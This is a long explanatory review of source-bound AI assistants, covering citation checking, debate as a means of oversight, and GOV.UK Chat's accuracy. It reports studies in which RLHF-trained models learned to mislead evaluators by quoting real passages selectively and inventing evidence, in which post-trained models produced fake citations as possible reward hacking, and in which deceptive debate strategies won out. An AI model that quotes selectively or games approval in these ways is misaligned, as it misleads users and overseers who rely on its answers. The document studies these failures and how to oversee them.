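Whether people check citations depends heavily on the setting. In the study by Ding and colleagues, readers could move the mouse over a citation's number to see its web address, which is a much weaker check than reading the page. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%, and more than half of the people who received citations never did it. Those who saw five citations were more likely to look at one.

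For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with links from other people's questions. People trusted answers with these random links less than answers with relevant ones, and those who looked at the random links trusted the answers no more than if there had been no citations. But people looked so rarely that random citations still raised trust overall. A citation that nobody opens can therefore make a reader more confident without making the answer more reliable. People also trusted answers less when they had checked the citations, although this may be because people check when they are already doubtful.

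Two studies from May 2026 observed what people did when they could check an answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could check the chatbot's answers by following the links in them, clicking a button to search the web, or using any other website. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

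Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on personal habit. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages (pages other than chatbots and AI summaries) on all six questions, and 63 never visited one. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and those who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check. Links supplied by the chatbot made up about 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited.

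Visiting a larger number of ordinary web pages did not predict better answers, but the researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict or only partly fit. One question was which investment firm had recently committed $5 billion to a fund for India. No firm had, but a search turned up several near matches, and the chatbot wrongly answered BlackRock. A passage from one clear and correct source might have helped much more than a page of search results. The study didn't test that, so it shows only that being free to search the web is not enough.

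People clicked on links far more often in the other study. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model that was right half the time. The screen displayed links and a search panel, and after each question participants reported how they had verified the answer. When the answer had no extra information about its reliability, people clicked a link 55.7% of the time and searched the web 34.2% of the time. The medical subject and the constant reminders to check probably encouraged them. Even so, they accepted about half of the wrong answers. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

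Another group saw the answer broken down into steps, each with a score for the model's uncertainty. They clicked links only 31.8% of the time and searched 24.7% of the time, and they were no more accurate, although the researchers had hoped the detail would help people judge when to trust the model. People seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking. Similarly, someone interviewed by Warren and colleagues said that a very confident AI must have "double-checked", "so I wouldn't need to do that". Adding a confidence score to a source-bound answer may therefore discourage people from opening the source.

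People may check an organisation's own assistant even less, because they tend to assume that it speaks for the organisation. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal held the airline responsible. But there is little direct research on how people use such assistants, and general warnings that an AI can make mistakes have had weak and mixed effects.

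Agnoli and colleagues report that 327 of the 3,481 AI Overviews in their health audit cited no sources, and that citations were less common when questions were longer, more complex or riskier. An assistant limited to a single source can avoid uncited answers by refusing to answer without a passage, but it can't ensure that people read the passage.

How often people open the passages can matter more than how well they check answers against them. Suppose people catch 81% of wrong answers when they read the passages, the estimate from Irons's experiment, and accept every answer they don't check. If they open the passages for 10% of answers, they catch about 8% of the wrong ones. If they open them for 56%, they catch about 45%. In the same experiment, people who read an AI explanation caught about 41%. Linking to a passage therefore helps people catch more errors than showing everyone an explanation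 only if they open the link more than half the time. This is a rough guide, because real readers will also reject some answers without checking.

Designers can avoid much of this problem by displaying the passage next to the claim, so that nobody has to follow a link. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a design in which citations expand in steps, first into excerpts from the source and then into the evidence that the source cites. In a laboratory study, people who used it wrote substantially better corrections of AI-generated claims, with about as much effort as people who used a chatbot to question the papers. For a handbook assistant, it would be enough to show the text of section 7.4 directly under the answer, with section 7.5 visible below it.

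## What happens when the assistant is rewarded for being believed?

Unlike the neutral search software in Irons's experiment, a source-bound assistant has probably been trained to win people's approval, including through the passages it picks. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which makes the assistant more likely to write answers that score well with a reward model like GopherCite's. If raters compare quotations with the source but don't read the rest of it, training favours quotations that look conclusive, whether or not they give a fair picture.

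Suppose raters see two answers to an employee's question about carer's leave. One quotes section 7.4 of the handbook and tells her she can take five days. The other adds that section 7.5 limits the leave to staff with a year's service. Both answers quote the handbook accurately, but the first is shorter and more welcome, and a rater who hasn't read section 7.5 may well prefer it.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Say one draft in ten leaves out section 7.5, and the reward model scores those drafts a little higher. If the assistant writes 16 drafts and shows the highest-scoring one, about 81% of its answers will leave out section 7.5, because 1 − 0.9¹⁶ is about 0.81. Neither the developers nor the model needs to have intended this.

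Restricting the assistant to a single source prevents only part of the problem. Requiring quotations to match the source exactly blocks invented ones but allows any genuine one, however much context it omits. The overseer can open the rest of the source, but will discover what was omitted only by reading it.

### Genuine quotations and judges who can't see the text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, studied people who had to rely on quotations chosen by a language model trying to convince them. The models read science fiction stories and argued about them to judges who could not see the text. Each question had two possible answers, one of them right. In a debate, two copies of a model defended opposite answers over three rounds. In the comparison, a single adviser defended one answer, which was wrong half the time.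 Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, and the judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

The main human test used only 47 questions, but each judge answered all of them, and debate did significantly better than a single adviser.

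Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations contributed by running both formats in three versions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was most accurate when it saw verified quotations alone, less accurate when the debaters or advisers could add arguments, and least accurate when it saw arguments without quotations. The researchers concluded that free text of any kind helped the side defending the wrong answer. A likely reason is that a model can write an argument for almost anything, while a story contains a limited number of sentences that make a false answer look true.

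This result supports designing assistants to show quotations and little else. It also fits Jain and colleagues' finding that quotations helped people most when the AI's reasoning and verdict were absent. However, Khan and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with human judges, and their judge only had to choose between two answers. An employee who asks an open question needs the assistant to state an answer, which involves some free text.

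A further experiment came closer to training on approval. For each turn, a model wrote several arguments, and a second model that had not read the story picked the most convincing. This selection made the judge more accurate with two debaters but less accurate with a single adviser, because it improved the adviser's defence of wrong answers more than its defence of right ones. An ordinary source-bound assistant is a single adviser, and raters who see only its quotations are in much the same position as the model that picked the arguments.

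### When more quotation does not help

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) reports an earlier, similar test with human debaters, most of them students from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser. Advisers quoted more of the story, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5% in debates, but this did not make up for having one person choose all the quotations.

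In 52% of the mistaken judgements that followed a conversation with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. That percentage is based on only about 25 mistakes, but it shows how selective quotation works in practice. The judges could ask the adviser anything, and some got the right passage through careful questioning, but the others didn't know what to ask for.

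When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one.

The GPT-4 result is a weak basis for trusting a current assistant. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. The AI moved people's attitudes on policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. However, the experiment measured changes of opinion, not belief in false claims about a text.

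Two earlier studies are closer to a single-source restriction, because their readers could open the text. The first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave online workers 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. One group had only the story. A second group also saw short excerpts that writers had picked to support each of the two answers, and a third saw the excerpts and the writers' arguments.

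Excerpts helped workers choose the right answer, but adding arguments did not. On about half of the questions, those whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Workers were also more likely to choose an answer presented with more excerpts. When arguments were present, each additional excerpt raised an answer's share of the choices by 4.2 percentage points, so training a model on choices like these would push it towards adding quotations.

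The writers in that study could not reply to each other, which might have explained why their arguments did not help judges. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same team therefore added counter-arguments with their own excerpts and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with excerpts alone and 72.2% with the full exchange, again not a significant difference.

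So it matters whether judges can see the text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage over a single adviser shrinks when judges can see the passage, and suggest that some of the advantage came from giving judges evidence they could not otherwise get. An overseer with a handbook is between these two situations. She can open the whole text, like the readers in Parrish's studies, but if she reads only what the assistant quotes, she is no better informed than the judges who had no story.

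### Training on approval, with the passage on the screen

One experiment directly tested whether access to the source protects people from a model trained on approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a small Llama 2 model answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They recruited 35 experienced readers to decide which answer was right. The readers saw the question, the model's argument and the entire passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, but had only three minutes.

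The researchers compared the model before and after RLHF, using two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about similar passages, and the other from the general preferences of chatbot users.

| | Reward from judgements of arguments | Reward from general preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% |
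| All judgements that were mistaken before training | 42.9% | 40.8% |
| All judgements that were mistaken after training | 58.5% | 48.2% |

After training with the first reward, the model was barely more accurate, but evaluators approved wrong answers 24.1 percentage points more often. Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they had not become careless, but more of them were now completely confident in wrong answers.

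Wen and colleagues describe several ways the trained model misled people. Its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than before, and their logical mistakes were harder to spot. It also made up more convincing evidence and selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. In one story, beings called the Belphins govern the Earth, and the question was whether they were robots or an alien race. Before training, the model wrongly answered that they were aliens, and an evaluator noticed that the fragment it quoted did not support this. After training, it gave the same wrong answer with better-chosen fragments, and an evaluator wrote that it "provides the evidence needed".

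A matching program would have caught the made-up quotations but not the selected fragments. The study does not separate the two, so it can't show how much of the increase a single-source restriction would have prevented. How closely the model resembled a source-bound assistant is also unclear. The list of training data gives only the question and the answer options as input, although some of the model's quotations came from the passage. If the model had to work without the passage, that would help explain why it made up so much.

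Even so, the experiment gives fairly clear evidence that overseers can miss many wrong answers. The evaluators had the source in front of them and an incentive to be right, but they still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers after the assistant was trained. They would surely have done better with more time, but overseers are short of time. A user who opens a handbook to check one answer may well spend less than three minutes on it.

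In a further test, the researchers rewarded the model only when its answer was correct. Its accuracy improved, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less than under the other rewards. On the reading questions, its explanations were usually unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. This suggests the problem came mainly from rewarding answers that looked right to people or to a model imitating them, and less from reinforcement learning itself.

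### What a citation reward teaches

Developers can reward citations directly, and the result depends on what they count. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure was meant to capture. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. On 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical research, the rate of invented citations across the models was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in the three original base models.

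Naboulsi then trained a simple scoring program on surface features of the citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. The program gave the higher score to the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time because they contained more citations. Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because the models may have been following the instruction to cite something. Proof would require changing the reward during training, which the study did not do.

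These models were writing references from memory, which a source-bound assistant with exact matching could not do. It could still learn to pile up genuine quotations. The workers in Parrish's first study favoured answers with more excerpts, but Ding and colleagues found that readers trusted five citations no more than one, so the effect probably depends on the setting.

A stricter reward could check whether the source supports each claim, but like citation precision and coverage, it would ignore omissions. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) shows how such a reward can go wrong. A model learned to write artificial research abstracts with eight required features, such as a particular research field, organism and type of data. Because the grader checked each feature separately, the trained model could score eight out of eight with one short sentence that mentioned them all.

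Rewarding confidence creates a different bias. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model to summarise information about users so that a second model could predict their behaviour. When the reward depended on the probability the second model assigned to the correct prediction, the summaries mostly covered users' activities and included little from the other sources. The first model kept the details that raised confidence most and dropped subtler ones. The project did not involve citations, but an assistant rewarded for being believed might similarly leave out an exception in section 7.5, because it would lower a reader's confidence in a simple answer.

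Other rewards have similar gaps. GopherCite's reward model learned from the judgments of people who had seen only a quotation, and Khan and Bhuyan found that rewarding correct final answers did not make citations more faithful. None of these projects trained an assistant on people's checks of its quotations and then measured what the quotations left out, so the size of the problem in a real source-bound assistant is unknown.

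A single source does make one remedy more practical, which is to have raters read the source themselves. A rater who reads the whole handbook once can grade hundreds of answers and mark down those that leave out section 7.5. If the assistant drew on many sources, they would differ from one answer to the next, and the rater would have to start again each time. Wen's test with accurate rewards suggests that paying more for raters who know the handbook would be worthwhile, provided they read it before they see the assistant's answers.

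### Would an opponent repair selective quotation?

Developers could add an opposing model that quotes section 7.5 whenever the assistant leaves it out, so they don't have to rely on raters to know the source. The employee could then confirm the condition with a local check, as easily as she confirmed the five days.

The results of Khan and Michael support this idea for people who can't see the text, but both studies also include cases where it failed. The most common reason Khan's judges chose the wrong answer was that the debater defending the right one had argued weakly, usually with poorly chosen quotations. In 46% of the human debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the honest side failed to make good use of important evidence. An opponent corrects selective quotation only if it finds the missing passage and recognises that it matters.

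Current models should be better at that than GPT-4 was. Recent experiments with people are encouraging, although they did not limit the debaters to a shared source. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments and then showed them arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar gap on claims about COVID-19, where people were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after hearing from a single adviser.

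Replacing the person with a weaker model is riskier. In Carro's experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues offer one explanation for such mixed results. On code and logic problems, a critic helped in three of five pairs of models, where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to repeat its opinion without checking it. Where a critic helped, further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit, so one objection with a quotation might be enough for a handbook assistant.

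Training the two models against each other can also limit reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. Without an opponent, approval kept rising after the solutions' accuracy had begun to fall. When the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without criticism, and then held up through much more training. Mathematics problems have no source passages to quote selectively, so this is only indirect evidence about source-bound answers.

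The opponent needs limits too, because it also earns its reward by convincing the judge. In early trials, Kenton's critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. The researchers had to cap its critiques at 150 words or fewer, which sometimes left too little room to explain a real mistake. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) let debating strategies compete over 20 rounds of selection. Strategies that won more debates generally led to more accurate judgements, as Khan had found, but in one run the strategies the researchers had labelled deceptive overtook the rational ones in the last two rounds.

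On balance, an opponent with the same source partly corrects selective quotation. It is most useful to overseers who would otherwise read only the assistant's quotations. Its value is less certain for those who search the source themselves, since written arguments did not help Parrish's readers. The opponent's quotations should also have to match the source exactly, and a short objection with a link to the passage is safer than a long argument. A company could test such an opponent on questions whose answers depend on a condition in another section of its handbook, counting how often it quotes the condition and how often it wrongly objects to a complete answer.

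## What does one source leave out, and can the reader tell?

An opposing model or a well-informed rater can catch an assistant that quotes selectively, but neither can supply a fact that the source lacks.

A reader who relies on one source can lose out in four ways. Comparing the answer with the cited passage reveals some of these losses and hides others:

| What goes wrong | Example | Can the cited passage reveal it? |
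|---|---|---|
| The source is silent | A handbook has no rule on leave for foster carers | Yes, if the assistant answers anyway, because no passage will support it. If the assistant abstains, the reader learns of the gap without checking. |
| The source is wrong or out of date | A page still lists last year's fee | No. The passage confirms the error, although an old date on the page may be a hint. |
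| Other sources disagree | One medical body recommends a test that another advises against | No, unless the source itself mentions the disagreement. |
| The assistant drops a qualification | A fee is refundable "within 14 days", and the answer leaves out the time limit | Yes, if the qualification is in the cited passage. No, if it is on another page. |

A gap in a source is easy to notice only when the source has nothing at all on the question. The handbook in the carer's leave example doesn't mention the new law but has a clear rule of its own, so the assistant has no reason to abstain. Someone usually has to look outside the source to discover an error or a disagreement, whereas a qualification left out of the answer is at least somewhere in the source.

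### GOV.UK Chat's own figures

GOV.UK Chat is a useful test case because both its makers and outsiders have published results. Before it launched in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS) ran two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. GDS reported in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope.

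If the 90% refers to the answers people received, then of every 100 questions within scope, 12 get no answer, about 79 get an accurate answer, and about nine get an inaccurate one. People who get no answer know they have to look elsewhere, but people who get an inaccurate answer don't.

GDS counts an answer as accurate only if its assessors, who include subject experts and automated tools, find that it meets all the standards of published government content. According to GDS, the answers that fail often address only part of the question. Many of them may therefore be true but incomplete, and a reader who checks each sentence against its source would find nothing wrong. The 90% figure also doesn't account for any mistakes in the guidance itself.

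The assistant also has less content than the website. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the tool from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), software reduced more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000 in 2025. The filter was mainly meant to remove documents likely to contain personal data, but it also removed content the team considered unsuitable for a chatbot. An answer can therefore be on GOV.UK but missing from the assistant's copy, and someone who gets no answer can't tell whether the content was filtered out or the guidance doesn't cover the question.

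The human review section of the same record describes review by the user, who can see which pages informed the answer and is encouraged to check them. Government experts review samples of answers, but the user is the only person overseeing any particular answer.

Later announcements contain no newer accuracy figure. At the launch, the Government Digital Service reported that 7,800 people had asked more than 15,000 questions since a quiet release in March, and that performance was the same as in the latest pilot. In August, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) described three introductory screens for new users. One reminds them that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check answers against the sources. Users had told the designers that the assistant felt more capable than they expected from a government chatbot, which may make people less inclined to open the links.

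### A house for a sister and a heating payment

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, tried the assistant in May 2026 and published its findings in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Some answers were good. When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return, the assistant correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and added that other factors might still require a return. It also explained how the government collects tax from people who don't file.

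LITRG also asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The assistant said it would not. But British tax law generally treats a gift like this as if the house had been sold at market value. Suppose a woman bought a house to let for £150,000 and gives it to her sister when it is worth £250,000. She may owe tax on a gain of £100,000, even though she received no money.

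LITRG doesn't report which pages the assistant linked to, so it's unclear whether she could have caught the error. If one of them explained the market-value rule, anyone who read it would have seen that it contradicted the answer. If the pages covered only inheritance tax on gifts, she would have found nothing about capital gains and might have taken that as confirmation.

The other failure is more instructive because the answer was partly right. LITRG asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to give back their "heating payment". The assistant recognised this as the winter fuel payment but began its answer with a flat no. People have to repay the money if their total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so someone with a £33,000 pension and £3,000 of taxable rent would have to.

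Further down, the answer did suggest checking whether income was over the threshold, and it linked to the right guidance. LITRG worried that people would stop reading after the first line. Even those who follow the link might find the £35,000 threshold, see that their pension is lower, and close the page without counting other income. The guidance is correct and relevant, but it can't include whether a particular reader has other income. The assistant could have asked "Do you have any other income?", since GDS gave it the ability during the pilots to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. That question would have been enough here.

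LITRG's tests suggested accuracy below 90%, but LITRG stresses that its sample was much smaller than the government's and covered only tax. It doesn't give the number of questions. If there were ten, an assistant with 90% accuracy would still give two or more inaccurate answers about a quarter of the time, so the tests can't show that the official figure is wrong. Tax may also be harder than average, because so many of its rules depend on circumstances that people don't think to mention. The tests do show that an assistant using only official guidance can give a confident and seriously misleading answer.

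### Fact-checkers leave the page

Research on how people judge websites seems to count against checking an answer within a single source. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar sites while thinking aloud. In one task, they compared articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy is the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States. The College is a far smaller group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples.

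All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Many of the historians thought both sites were reliable, and most of the students preferred the College's. The historians and students had mostly stayed on the page, where they read closely and gave weight to the name, logo, layout and references, all of which a publisher controls. The fact-checkers glanced at the page and then opened new tabs to find out what others had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*. It led the fact-checkers to better conclusions in less time.

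An employee who opens section 7.4 to confirm an answer is staying on the page, just as the historians did. They were trying to judge whether a site deserved trust, and its own contents were poor evidence of that. She is checking whether the handbook contains the rule that the assistant reported, and the best way to do that is to read the handbook. The research is therefore mainly a reason to avoid choosing a source badly, or judging its reliability by what it says about itself. If someone competent has already investigated the publisher, each reader doesn't have to.

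This defence is weaker when readers accept web pages that a research notebook recommends, which puts them in the position of Wineburg and McGrew's students.

Lateral reading also doesn't fully protect a reader whose source has a good publisher. It shows who is behind a site and how far to trust them in general, but a trustworthy employer can still have an outdated section 7.4. To discover that, the employee would have to check the rule itself, perhaps by searching for the current law on carer's leave. One search might have been enough, but readers shouldn't expect too much from searching, since Yazan and colleagues found that people who visited more web pages didn't answer more accurately. A sensible compromise is to check ordinary answers within the source and to search outside it when a mistake would be serious, as with five days of lost leave or a house.

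### Letting the model add what it remembers

A model strictly limited to one source is told to ignore what it learned in training, and an early project measured what its answers lose as a result. *chatClimate* (2023) describes a prototype based on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The researchers put 13 questions to three versions. The first was GPT-4 on its own. The second could use only passages from the reports, had to give a page and reference, and was told to reply "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer. The third, a hybrid, could combine the passages with GPT-4's own knowledge.

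IPCC authors on the team then scored the answers for accuracy, and the hybrid did best. When asked whether the world could still limit warming to 1.5°C, both versions with access to the reports gave the size and timing of the emissions cuts needed, while GPT-4 alone answered in more general terms. The test used only 13 questions, an old model and assessors from the project itself, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Still, it suggests that even a source as thorough as the IPCC's reports can leave out things that experts want in an answer.

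The hybrid's extra accuracy is hard for readers to verify, since they have no page to check a sentence from memory against. A designer can label such sentences so that readers know which ones they can check. Memory and reports also go out of date. The IPCC published the main volumes of its latest assessment between 2021 and 2023, and emissions since then have used up part of the remaining carbon budget. A faithful answer from those reports to the question about 1.5°C would now be too optimistic, although nothing in them was wrong when the IPCC published them.

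A model's memory can also help identify a bad source. In May 2024, Google's search engine told people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) points out that both answers faithfully reported pages the software had retrieved, a joke in a forum and a satirical article. The model "knew better", according to the paper, but nothing in the answers showed it, and a reader who compared them with the pages would have found that they matched.

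The paper argues against any fixed rule for these conflicts, whether it favours the source or the model's memory. The right choice depends on how often the sources in a given product are correct, combined with evidence about the particular fact. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a source is right 98% of the time and the model's memory 80% of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that one of the two is right. When they disagree, the odds in favour of the source are

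(0.98 × 0.20) : (0.80 × 0.02), or about 12 to 1.

The assistant should then follow the source. For a forum that is right only 60% of the time, the odds that the forum is right are (0.60 × 0.20) : (0.80 × 0.40), or 3 to 8, so the model's memory is more likely to be correct. An assistant restricted to a well-kept handbook should therefore normally report what the handbook contains, but a search engine should not treat a random web page the same way.

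In this example, a disagreement also raises the chance that the good source is wrong, from 2% to about 8%. The assistant could therefore give the handbook's answer and add that it conflicts with what the model learned elsewhere. The system in *Don't Pick a Winner* does something similar by stating both answers before committing to one. If the model's training text included the new law, such a note would have given the employee a reason to check the answer. But the note would also appear whenever her employer's rules were just unusual, and staff might learn to ignore it. The paper cites earlier evidence that models' memories are reliable on popular subjects and unreliable on obscure ones, and one company's leave policy is very obscure.

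### Would more sources have revealed the disagreement?

Limiting an assistant to one source hurts the reader only if a wider search would have shown them something useful. If two sources conflict, a good synthesis would report the conflict and explain which one to follow. Recent research suggests that models often follow one source without mentioning the conflict.

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, questions with two documents that supported incompatible answers. They instructed the model to describe any disagreement before answering, but it acknowledged the conflict in only 35.3% of 1,500 answers. For example, when one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, the model simply answered 1989.

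The researchers then looked at the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. One pattern in the middle layers predicted almost perfectly which document the model was about to follow. A second, weaker pattern in later layers was related to whether it would mention the conflict. When they strengthened the second pattern and also pushed against one-sided answers, the model acknowledged the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where the instruction had failed. Choosing a source and disclosing the choice thus seem to be partly separate processes, and a developer could monitor for cases where the model does one without the other. Much larger models may disclose conflicts more often, so the 35.3% is not a guide to current products.

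Larger models had trouble on a different task. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models documents that disagreed about contentious subjects and asked them to write short reports. The researchers split each report into claims, compared every claim with every document, and counted a claim as conflicted if at least one document supported it and at least one contradicted it. Across 100 reports, 51% of the claims by GPT-5.4 Mini were conflicted, as were 53% by GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% by Qwen3-32B. Detailed instructions to hedge, name the source of each claim and point out conflicts changed these figures by no more than two percentage points.

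The scoring is somewhat unfair to careful writers. A report that accurately attributes one view to one document and the opposite view to another can lose marks on both claims, even though it tells the reader what the disagreement is. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the results suggestive. They also deliberately chose subjects on which sources conflict. They cite earlier work in which Siyi Liu and others found that searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of questions, even unambiguous ones, so for most questions a wider search may reveal no conflict.

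Their method also shows a weakness in measures that count a claim as supported if any document supports it, like the one Xu and colleagues used in their audit of AI Overviews. A multi-source answer can score well on such a measure while ignoring half of its sources. A reader who opens the one link that supports a claim can't tell what the answer left out any better than the employee with her handbook could.

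Models do better when they are told that their sources conflict. Liu and colleagues gave models ten search results for each of a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, then told them which of their claims the documents disagreed on. On the questions with such disagreements, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed only five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. Its overall accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%.

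One of the failures concerned chewing gum in Singapore, where importing and selling gum is illegal but chewing it is not. Another model started with the right answer and changed it because several authoritative-looking pages were wrong. The method treats all documents equally, so enough wrong pages can outweigh a correct one, and someone still has to judge which source to believe.

Pages from a single publisher can also disagree. Among 80,000 pages from many departments, one may give a new fee while an older guide still lists the previous one. The Government Digital Service tries to prevent this by filtering for authoritative and current pages before the search and giving some types of document extra weight when ranking the results. If two conflicting pages still get through, the model may use one without mentioning the other, and a reader who checks the citation will find that it supports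 the answer.

### Choosing the source in advance

The best defence of the single-source restriction is that most readers are badly placed to judge which sources are reliable. If an accountable organisation chooses and maintains the source, people with the necessary knowledge make that judgement once for everyone. When the law changes, they can correct one page instead of hoping that every reader notices.

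Broome (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, relays an example from Giorgio Di Tunno and Neil Starr, who work at the Department for Business and Trade. Someone who searched Google for the cost of setting up a charity got an AI Overview that gave the price as £40 by post or £13 online. The official fees for registering a company had been £124 by post and £100 online since 1 February. An assistant restricted to the official page would have had the correct fees, and the person could have checked them there. But it would have needed another page to explain that these fees apply only to charities that register as companies.

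General chatbots, which are not limited to a single source, also miss changes and qualifications. The British charity Full Fact asked several of them the same questions every day for ten weeks and examined their answers to 22 questions in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. So an assistant with more sources does not necessarily leave out less. GOV.UK Chat could also present one nation's rules as UK-wide, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland publish much of their own guidance on other websites.

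How much an accountable publisher helps depends on what it takes responsibility for. The British government takes responsibility for its guidance, but GOV.UK Chat does not give advice, and LITRG reminds readers that taxpayers are still responsible for following the tax rules. The woman who gives her sister a house can hold the government to its published rule on gifts, but she can't count on the same protection if she relies on the assistant's mistaken version of that rule. This may be why LITRG recommends taking screenshots.

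A publisher may also have an interest in the answer. On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as offering "simple answers only from official government sources". Céline Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent, notes in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. If a health secretary changed an agency's page on vaccines for political reasons, an assistant restricted to that page would repeat the change, and a reader who checked the answer against the page would find that they matched. The reader would have to consult other medical bodies to learn that they disagreed.

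Official records can also restrain the people in charge of them, because years of accumulated documents are harder to change to fit an official's claims than a single page is. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that America.gov contradicted President Trump's claims about the 2020 election on its first day, and that the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found it generally gave evidence-based answers backed by government records.

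### What a refusal tells the reader

Declining to answer is the only safeguard that can reveal a gap without any work by the reader. When GOV.UK Chat declines a question, the person knows they still need an answer. The Government Digital Service prefers a partial answer with stated limits, or no answer, to a misleading one. A partial answer is more useful if it lists what is missing, because the reader then knows what to ask next.

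A refusal alone doesn't show the reader why the assistant didn't answer. In the GOV.UK pilots, people sometimes got no answer because the assistant couldn't confidently handle the way they had phrased a question, even though the relevant guidance may have existed. GDS introduced clarifying questions partly for this reason.

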